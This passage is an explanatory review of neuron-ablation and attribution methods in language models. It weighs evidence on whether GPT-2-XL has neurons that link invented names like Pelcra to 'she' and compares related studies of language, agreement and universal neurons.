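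The replacement value also affects how much the result changes for each name. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after Pelcra and 2 after Pelcrad, and each unit of activation raises the logit of "she" relative to "he" by 0.2. Setting the activation to zero lowers "she" relative to "he" by 0.6 after Pelcra and by 0.4 after Pelcrad. Setting it to 2.5, the average of the two activations, lowers "she" by 0.1 after Pelcra and raises it by 0.1 after Pelcrad. The target is "she" after Pelcra and "he" after Pelcrad, so the average logit difference between the target and the other pronoun falls by 0.1 with either replacement value.

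In a balanced experiment, setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average should give similar results if the neuron's influence is roughly linear. But zeroing moves the model's activations on each sentence much further from normal, which leaves more room for side effects. In their work on ablation as a dose, Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a neuron to zero, or to its average over a large dataset, removes a different amount of signal from each prompt. Only setting it to the midpoint of its values on two paired prompts removes exactly the signal that distinguishes them.

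Duan and colleagues only set neurons to zero, but setting them to their averages instead can change the result a great deal. In Llama, zeroing 50 neurons lowered the expected answer on stereotype items by 21 percentage points, while setting them to their averages lowered it by only 6. In Olmo, however, even average ablation lowered the expected answer on factual items from 90% to 58%, a larger drop than on the stereotype items used to find the neurons. The neurons' entanglement with stated gender is therefore not just a side effect of zeroing.

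### Activity and necessity

Research on neurons for particular languages suggests that even if the name neurons are active only after vowel endings, this would not be enough to show that they are specific to the effect.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compares two ways of finding neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B. An older method picks neurons that tend to be active in one language. The new method traces the model's output back through the network and picks neurons with an unusual pattern of contributions in that language. Le and Li then masked each set of neurons and gave the model a four-option test in each language, where guessing would score 25%.

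| Neurons masked | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by contribution | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| English, chosen by contribution | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese, chosen by contribution | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, as many as in the Chinese set | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

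Masking the neurons most characteristically active in Vietnamese did not lower the model's performance in that language, but masking neurons chosen by contribution reduced it to chance.

Le and Li describe the contribution-based neurons as selective for a language without being exclusive to it. Only the Vietnamese set fits that description, and disabling it still removed about half of the model's margin over guessing in English and two thirds in Chinese. Disabling the English set lowered performance in all three languages, while disabling the Chinese set lowered performance in Chinese less than disabling random neurons did. Attribution is better than activity at finding neurons that matter, but those neurons may matter for more than one thing. The GPT-2-XL study also chose its neurons by attribution.

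Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, asked when a model has separable neurons for a domain. In three models with a combined 939,008 neurons, they calculated what share of each neuron's activity fell in each of four academic subject areas, such as biomedicine and the humanities. No neuron had more than 60% of its activity in a single area, although a simple probe could identify the area from the models' activations with over 85% accuracy. When they masked the 2% of neurons most typical of an area, accuracy in that area fell at most 2.4 times as much as in the others.

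They then did the same with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Around 1% of neurons passed the 60% threshold, and masking a domain's neurons made the model's predictions much worse in that domain but barely affected the others. In Mistral-7B, masking the Chinese neurons raised the average prediction error by 8.58 on Chinese text and by 0.013 on English text, after subtracting the effect of masking random neurons. These increases are in the same logarithmic units as the logit difference.

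Armstrong and colleagues also chose neurons by activity but found that they mattered a great deal, which seems to contradict Le and Li. The studies measured activity differently, and one tested exam questions while the other tested the prediction of running text, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results. A neuron's activity is not always a good guide to whether it is necessary, which can only be established by an intervention.

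Even the clean separation between languages depended on which tests were run. Masking the neurons for code also lowered accuracy on English mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points, although these neurons had seemed to serve only code when tested on the four original domains. If masking a set of name neurons left implicit causality intact, those neurons could also serve something that nobody had tested.

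Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separable neurons form where the training text divides into parts with different tokens, as it does with Chinese and English. If they are right, neurons dedicated to name endings would be surprising. Sentences about women with names like Anna look much like other sentences about women, so the model should learn to handle them together.

### Backups and causes spread over many neurons

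Cross-task ablation can also mislead, because the rest of the model may compensate for the neurons removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes later attention layers compensating for an earlier one that researchers have removed. Suppose the name neurons also help to produce "she" after "the woman", but other neurons take over when they are ablated. The model would still complete the stated-gender sentences correctly, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the name neurons play no part in them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found such compensation to be imperfect and noisy, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor. They can instead measure $c_j$ and the neurons' activity after "the woman" in the intact model, where there is no ablation to compensate for.

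The opposite mistake can also occur when single neurons serve several unrelated functions. Disabling those neurons can impair two abilities that the model computes separately, so no dissociation appears.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoided neurons for this reason. They split the weights of a small four-layer language model into thousands of simple parts, trained so that the model needs as few as possible for any given text. They then examined how the model predicts "her", with 59% probability, after "The princess lost".

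Two pathways contributed most. One carries the female gender of "princess" to the next word, and removing its last part changed the top prediction to "his". The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns in general more likely. Predicting a pronoun and choosing its gender are therefore partly separate in this model, and a study that compared only "her" with "his" would miss the second pathway, which raises both.

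With only six parts active, the probability of "her" rose to 90%. When the researchers partly reactivated the other parts in the most harmful combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.05%. A version that held up much better under this test needed 150 parts. A small set that can produce an answer may thus be a small fraction of what the model uses, much of which suppresses other answers.

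In the same work, the parts that lead to "his" after "The prince lost" were also active in many female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six parts from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". The model seems to default to "his" unless something indicates a woman. This might also explain the preference that remained after ablation in the name task.

### A missing ability and missing neurons

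GPT-2-XL showed no effect in the sound–shape task for ablation to remove, so the task can't support the conclusion that the model has no specialised neurons for abilities it lacks. The conclusion doesn't follow from the other two tasks either, because a model could have specialised neurons for the abilities it has and also for some it lacks.

Neurons can respond to a feature without visibly affecting the model's output. Armstrong and colleagues found that a probe could easily read subject areas from a model, although no dedicated neurons supplied that information. Ahmad and colleagues found neurons that write words for "true" or "false" but in the intact model did not support its true-or-false verdicts, or even worked against them. Some began to support the right verdict only after the researchers reversed the signal in one or two other neurons. Ordinary ablation would have suggested that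 these neurons play no useful part.

To show that GPT-2-XL doesn't encode the round sound of words like *maluma*, researchers would need to look for that information directly. They could train a probe to separate round-sounding from spiky-sounding words and test it on new ones. They could also strengthen the signal the probe had learned to use and see whether the model began to choose the matching shape. If both tests failed in several layers and with more than one way of asking the question, that would be reasonable evidence that the model lacks the information.

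### What the ablation does establish

The central causal result holds despite the objections. Switching off 50 neurons nearly eliminated both average effects on held-out sentences, which could not have happened if the neurons were merely correlated with the effects. Backup components evidently did not restore either effect.

It is also quite plausible that so few neurons could have so much influence. In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, reversing the signal in one or two neurons removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct true-or-false verdict.

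A pronoun neuron would also be a real cause of the effect. If the preference for "she" after Pelcra reaches the output through neurons that promote "she" for anyone who seems to be a woman, removing those neurons does abolish the effect, and the experiment has correctly identified part of the pathway. But it would be a mistake to call those neurons the model's knowledge of how names sound. For implicit causality, nearly all scores collapsed to zero, which makes a general pronoun mechanism the more likely explanation. For names, the evidence is more evenly balanced, but the same explanation would be more likely if the selection did use direct effects.

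Researchers could still use neurons near the output to trace which attention heads and earlier neurons activate them after Pelcra but not after Pelcrad, and then check whether those earlier components also respond to Mary. An earlier neuron that responded to the *-a* of an invented name but not to "the woman" would be a much better candidate for the sound–gender association than anything the current experiment can identify.

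## How far the findings carry to other tasks, models and languages

A finding about neurons can generalise to new items, to other tasks that use the same knowledge, to other models and to other languages. Duan and colleagues tested only whether their findings held for new items. They used one model and English sentences, and checked each set of neurons only on the task it came from. Most of the evidence about the other three kinds of generalisation comes from studies of grammar, which use far more test sentences and cover more models and languages.

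### New items

The held-out test measures only a modest form of generalisation, because both halves of the name task come from the same list of 16 name pairs. The test would be weaker still if the researchers put one sentence from every pair in each half, which is consistent with the published statistics. They would then have selected neurons using one name, such as Pelcra, and tested them on its partner, Pelcrad.

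Success on held-out names also doesn't mean that a different list of names would have produced the same 50 neurons. The best evidence on this comes from a study of agreement by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, posted in December 2025 and published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They looked for the units behind 67 points of English grammar in seven models, including GPT-2-XL. They mostly used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each point. Each pair has one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical sentence.

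Two halves of 500 pairs mostly produced the same units. With five groups of 200 pairs, the share of units common to all five selections ranged from 21% to 84%, partly because five lists are less likely to agree than two. In a much smaller collection of 40 pairs, the two halves agreed less with each other than the whole collection did with BLiMP, probably because 20 pairs are too few for a stable selection. The name task, which has only eight pairs' worth of sentences in each half, probably has the same problem.

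### Different kinds of agreement

Grammatical agreement is useful for studying generalisation across tasks because several constructions require one word to match another. A verb must match its subject ("the dogs bark"), a determiner must match its noun ("these dogs"), and a reflexive pronoun, or anaphor, must match the person it refers to ("the girl saw herself"). A model could use the same units for all of these or learn each one separately.

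Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected the top 1% of units for each point of grammar, then counted how many each pair of selections shared. Two random selections would share 1%. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Type of agreement | Shared within the type | Shared with other types of agreement | Shared with the rest of grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 69% | 22% | 8% |
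| Subject and verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Anaphor | 23% | 15% | 6% |

The three types of agreement clearly share units, but other traditional categories don't in the same way. For example, points of grammar that involve quantifiers shared 2% of their units with each other and 3% with everything else. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 points, and the most general one, in Google's Gemma, was selected for 52.

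Some of the overlap within a type probably arises because the sentences are similar. The pair with the highest overlap, 86%, tests the same rule twice, once with the wrong noun and once with the wrong determiner.

The anaphor row is the most relevant to Pelcra. It covers only two points of grammar, gender ("herself" or "himself") and number ("herself" or "themselves"), so its 23% is the overlap between them. The name task and implicit causality both end in a choice between "she" and "he". If tasks as different as matching "these" to "dogs" and "dogs" to "bark" share a fifth of their units, one would expect the name task and implicit causality to share at least as much. The comparison is indirect, though, because the units in these percentages are dimensions of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons.

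As a control in the same study, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. They then looked for units that separated the original sentences from the altered ones. These units overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, and the researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly track grammar. But 13% is well above the 6% to 8% overlap between the agreement units and those for the rest of grammar, so some of the shared units may respond to any word that doesn't fit its sentence.

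### What removing the agreement units did

In the ablation test, a model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on held-out pairs, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% of units set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
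| 5% of units set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% of units set to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |

In the first two rows, removing the selected units does several times as much harm as removing random ones. The difference nearly disappears when the researchers remove 5% of units, presumably because removing that many disrupts the model whichever ones they choose.

The last row matters more for GPT-2-XL. In five of the models, the average value was almost exactly zero, so the two kinds of ablation were nearly the same. The extra harm from random units must therefore come mostly from Gemma and GPT-2-XL. It is unknown how much of the difference between selected and random units in GPT-2-XL would remain with a different replacement value.

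The losses also varied widely between models, around an average of 7.6 points. Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, while the other five averaged 3.9. GPT-2-XL apparently lost 4.1, if the paper lists the losses in the same order as the models.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the units for each point of grammar and tested the model only on that same point. They didn't, for example, remove the units for subject-verb agreement ("the dogs bark") and then test reflexive pronouns such as "herself". They therefore have no direct evidence that the shared units contribute to more than one point of grammar, and they acknowledge that their analysis of sharing is mainly correlational. The GPT-2-XL study also lacks this kind of cross-task ablation.

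### A network for language in general

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the localizer method much more broadly, to find units that respond to language in general. They compared each unit's activity on sentences with its activity on lists of nonwords, the same contrast neuroscientists use to find the brain's language regions. Removing the units that best distinguished sentences from nonwords impaired the models' performance on language tasks more than removing the same number of other units.

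An article from EPFL, the Swiss university where AlKhamissi works, compares this to a stroke that destroys a person's language but leaves other abilities intact. It isn't fully settled how far the comparison holds, and in the article AlKhamissi asks whether a model that also processes images would still recognise objects and do mathematics after losing its language units.

If such units exist in GPT-2-XL, a few of them could be among the top 50 for names. Removing them would weaken the preference for "she" after Pelcra, but it would also disrupt much of the model's other behavior, and readers couldn't detect that wider damage from the random controls or the published scores.

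The two localizer studies also show that how general the units appear depends heavily on the contrast the experimenter chooses. Comparing sentences with nonwords finds units for "language", and comparing "these dogs" with "this dogs" finds units for agreement. Likewise, scoring neurons by the preference for one pronoun over another finds units for that preference, whether or not they have anything to do with names.

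### Neurons for parts of speech

Parts of speech are a narrower category than a whole language but a broader one than a single rule. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for feed-forward neurons in Llama 3 (8B) that influence whether the next word is a verb, noun, adjective or adverb. They took unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus and had another language model write ten continuations for each. They counted the next word's part of speech as predictable, and kept the sentence, only if all ten continuations matched the original's part of speech.

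They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the slope, which they averaged over several steps as Dai and colleagues had done. For each sentence, they kept the top 5% of neurons in every layer. They then chose the 100 neurons per layer that turned up most often for each part of speech, and dropped those that were about equally common for all four parts of speech. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Choosing neurons by how often they turn up excludes neurons like the invented Pelcrad neuron, which affects a single name.

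The researchers then switched off the selected neurons and counted how often the model's next word changed to a different part of speech. Each column is for one original part of speech:

| Neurons switched off | Adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 59.2% | 46.3% | 37.0% | 22.3% |
| Random | 4.1% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

These neurons clearly influence the next word, but the experiment doesn't show that verbs and nouns depend on different neurons. The researchers seem to have switched off the whole set at once, and some of its neurons had scored highly for more than one part of speech. A double dissociation would require switching off only the verb neurons and finding that the model could still produce nouns. General damage to the model could also explain part of the result, since any change in the next word's part of speech counts, even one that makes the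 sentence nonsense.

They also trained a classifier to predict part of speech. Its input was which of the selected neurons were among the most influential for a new sentence. Using just 97 neurons in the last layer, it was right 91% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because the influence scores are calculated from the word the model is about to produce, so the classifier's input already depends on the answer.

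### What this implies for a narrow effect

The grammar studies are compatible with neurons specialised for narrow functions. In the agreement study, many points of grammar had consistent units that they shared with few others. But a distinctive set of units is easier to explain for a rule that applies in almost every sentence than for one about unfamiliar names. A rule about names also depends on processes that the model uses anyway, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to and which gender it should have.

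Duan and colleagues brought the average name effect almost to zero by switching off only 0.016% of GPT-2-XL's neurons, which also suggests that these neurons may sit at a bottleneck near the output, where many kinds of evidence about gender meet. When Saki Norouzi and colleagues switched off 1.1% of Llama's neurons, most of its noun predictions stayed in the same category. The two studies used different measures, though, and a weak average preference is much easier to cancel than a confident choice of noun.

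### The same neurons after a new training run

Other models could show the same behaviour, have a small set of neurons that control it, or use the same neurons. The evidence is strongest for the behaviour, since GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and Vicuna all use "she" more often after names like Pelcra.

The most favourable test of whether individual neurons carry over to other models compares models that have the same design and training text but start from different random weights. Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2024 with five versions of GPT-2 medium and five of GPT-2 small. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for every neuron in one version, looked for the most similar neuron in each of the others.

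With thousands of candidates, even a meaningless neuron will find a partner that resembles it somewhat. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. The baseline $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}$ is the same correlation after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of $m$, which keeps the layer's information but destroys the identity of its neurons. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5.

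In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this standard, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues regard these low percentages as further evidence that the single neuron is the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. They also suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but they had too few models to tell. If larger models do have fewer, a neuron found in GPT-2-XL would be less likely to have a counterpart in other models.

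Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at 100,000 steps to 5.7% at 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The shares are slightly higher than in the earlier study, perhaps because Nandan and colleagues compared models two at a time instead of averaging over all four comparisons.

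They also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others had little effect. Taken literally, this means a model can lose about 94% of its neurons with little change in its predictions, which is hard to believe. They may have switched off only an equal number of other neurons as a control, but the paper doesn't describe such a control. The safer conclusion is that universal neurons matter more than their small number suggests.

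For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons that are most active on the letter by itself and next most active on tokens that begin with it. These neurons would not help with Pelcra and Pelcrad, because the end of the name matters. If the tokenizer splits off *ad*, a neuron for the letter *a* would respond to it, although the name ends in *d*.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a coherent group of tokens. So if any of the name neurons in GPT-2-XL have counterparts in other models, they are most likely the ones that raise the probability of the pronoun. The neurons that respond to a name's ending could differ from one training run to the next, even if every run learned the same rule.

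### One ability, divided in different ways

*Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) gives a clear example of such differences. The researchers trained eight small French models on Wikipedia, using the older LSTM design. French adjectives and some participles must match the noun's gender, as in *la robe est bleue* ("the dress is blue") and *la robe est tombée* ("the dress fell"). Each model had only 1,300 units, so the researchers could switch off every unit in turn without needing attribution scores.

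In each model, between one and five units were critical. Removing one of them could lower accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest sentences, where a noun of the other gender stands between the subject and the adjective. The same units were critical for both adjectives and participles.

However, the models differed in how many units they used for gender. Two models that differed only in their starting weights each had a single unit for the gender of both singular and plural nouns. Two others had one unit for the gender of singular nouns and another for plural nouns. A researcher who studied only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how LSTMs in general represent gender.

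Removing the critical units mostly damaged feminine agreement and left masculine agreement largely intact. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the model's weights produce masculine agreement by default, without any special signal, while feminine agreement requires active units. This resembles the default to "he" in English, though here gender is a grammatical property of nouns like *robe* rather than the gender of a person.

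Transformers may not need such units. An LSTM has to carry the gender of *robe* forward word by word until it reaches the adjective, which favours a dedicated unit, whereas a transformer can use attention to go back to the noun directly. The researchers leave open whether transformers develop the same sparse mechanism.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the neuron result for names on a newer model. Members of the same team have since moved on to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Duan, Cai and others that measures how selectively each unit responds to a particular point of syntax and follows such units through training. Removing the selective units made models worse at predicting grammatical sentences. That supports the general approach but has no bearing on the result for names such as Pelcra.

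There is no great technical obstacle to a replication. In Llama-style models, each hidden unit of the feed-forward block is the product of two numbers, an ordinary value $u_j$ and a gate $g_j$, so it is less obvious what to call the neuron's activation. For the attribution score it makes no difference. If $D$ is the logit difference, the chain rule gives

$$u_j\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial u_j} \;=\; g_j\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial g_j} \;=\; u_j g_j\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial (u_j g_j)}$$

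All three choices produce the same ranking, and setting any of the three to zero removes the neuron's output. It also makes no difference which of the three the researcher doubles, as long as they double only one.

The ten retrained GPT-2 models would be a good place to start, because they are small and researchers already know which of their neurons correspond. If the name effect appeared in most of them, researchers could check whether 50 neurons are always enough to remove it, and whether the neurons selected in different models correspond. If the effect appeared in only two or three, the borderline result in GPT-2-XL would look more like an accident of one training run.

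### Agreement across languages

Researchers can use multilingual models to test whether units selected in one language also serve another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their analysis in Gemma with 45 points of Russian grammar and 38 of Chinese. Within each language, the units selected using one half of the sentences again overlapped with those selected using the other half, by an average of 66% in Russian and 82% in Chinese.

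The table shows how many units each type of agreement shared with other parts of grammar. The ranges cover the different types, and chance is again 1%.

| | Other agreement, same language | Rest of grammar, same language | Agreement in English | Rest of English grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 22–26% | 16–19% | 9–11% | 5–6% |
| Chinese | 0.5–2.5% | 1.2–2.1% | 0.9–4.0% | 1.1–2.3% |

The Russian results resemble the English ones, and the two languages share some agreement units. The paper describes the same pattern for Chinese, but the figures hardly support that, because different types of Chinese agreement share about as little with each other as with the rest of Chinese grammar. One reason may be that "agreement" covers something different in Chinese, where nouns take counting words that depend on what the noun refers to, such as the object's shape or whether it is alive.

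Written Chinese also distinguishes "he" from "she", although the two sound the same. The units for that distinction had a 0.9% overlap with the English agreement units, no more than expected by chance.

The researchers compared the units involved in subject-verb agreement across 57 languages. Languages with similar syntax shared more of these units, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 language pairs. In a larger set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton.

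### Training on one language before English

In a large multilingual model, it is hard to know which language influenced which. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* avoids this problem by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on two languages each. Each model's first language was one of 15, including German and Japanese, and its second was always English. Training on English began either at the start or after a quarter, half or three quarters of the steps.

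The researchers selected the 5% of units in each part of the model that responded most reliably to grammatical English. Switching these off lowered accuracy on BLiMP by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. English-only versions of the models scored about 77%, and guessing would score 50%, so the loss is roughly a tenth of the margin over guessing, which is small for removing one unit in 20. However, accuracy changes only when a model's preference between two sentences reverses, so switching off the units may have weakened many preferences without affecting the score.

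The study also removed dimensions of the residual stream, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues had done. On ordinary English sentences, removing the selected dimensions did no more harm than removing random ones. This fits the small difference that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found when they removed 5%, and suggests that neurons inside the blocks are better targets.

When English came later in training, similar first languages led to somewhat similar sets of English grammar units, with a correlation of around −0.25 between linguistic distance and the number of shared units. There was no reliable relationship when the model learned both languages from the start.

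The researchers also found that the units that responded to grammar changed when they put a translation into the first language before the English sentence, even though the model and the English sentences stayed the same. Most of these units had been in the middle of the 12-layer model, but with the translation they were concentrated near the end, and only a fairly small part of the original set remained. Neurons selected using isolated sentences, such as those behind "Although Pelcra was sick", may likewise differ from those the model uses when Pelcra appears halfway through a story.

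Attention units also carried the translation's influence. The effect of removing them depended on how far the first language was from English, but the effect of removing feed-forward neurons did not. Duan and colleagues searched only feed-forward neurons, so they would have missed a similar influence on names.

### Why names make a good test

Subject-verb agreement is a limited test of generality because it works in broadly the same way in the languages that have it. Verbs match their subjects in both Russian and English, for example. The link between a name's ending and gender varies more across languages. A final vowel suggests a woman's name in Polish but is a weak cue to gender in Japanese. A neuron that links final vowels with women in general should therefore behave differently from one that has learned the endings of English names.

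Suppose a researcher selects neurons in a multilingual model using English names, then measures whether each one is active and favours feminine words in other settings. The main possibilities make these predictions:

| What the neuron responds to or does | Vowel-ending name in English | Vowel-ending name in Polish | Vowel-ending name in Japanese | "The woman" in English | "The woman" in Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
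| Links final vowels with women in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Knows the endings of European names | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knows the endings of English names | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Represents a female person in any language | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes the English word "she" | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

English names alone can't separate any of these. Polish and Japanese names separate most of them, and sentences about "the woman" separate the rest.

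A Polish version would also avoid relying on pronouns. Polish past-tense verbs, like Russian ones, change form to match the subject's gender, so the researcher can compare two verb endings after the name. If the neurons affected "she" and "he" but not the verb endings, they would probably be specific to English pronouns.

The Japanese version needs more care. Pelcra would look foreign in a Japanese sentence, and the model might apply patterns it learned from European names. The researcher would need invented names that look Japanese, preferably written in a phonetic script, because the characters in most Japanese names have meanings that can suggest a gender. Japanese also uses pronouns sparingly, so the sentence would have to make "he" or "she" a natural continuation. The researcher would also need human answers in each language to judge whether the model's answers are human-like.

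A negative result in Polish would be ambiguous unless the model showed the effect in Polish. Even then, the neurons selected in English could fail in Polish because the model had learned the same rule with separate neurons in each language, just as Gemma uses mostly different units for agreement in Russian and English.

Bilingual models like those in the crosslinguistic study, whose 15 first languages include Polish and Japanese, would allow a more direct experiment. A researcher would give a Polish-first model and a Japanese-first model the same English text, then test them on the same English names. If models transfer what they have learned about names, the Polish-first model should prefer "she" after Pelcra more strongly, at least early in its exposure to English. If they learn the endings of English names afresh, the first language should make little difference.
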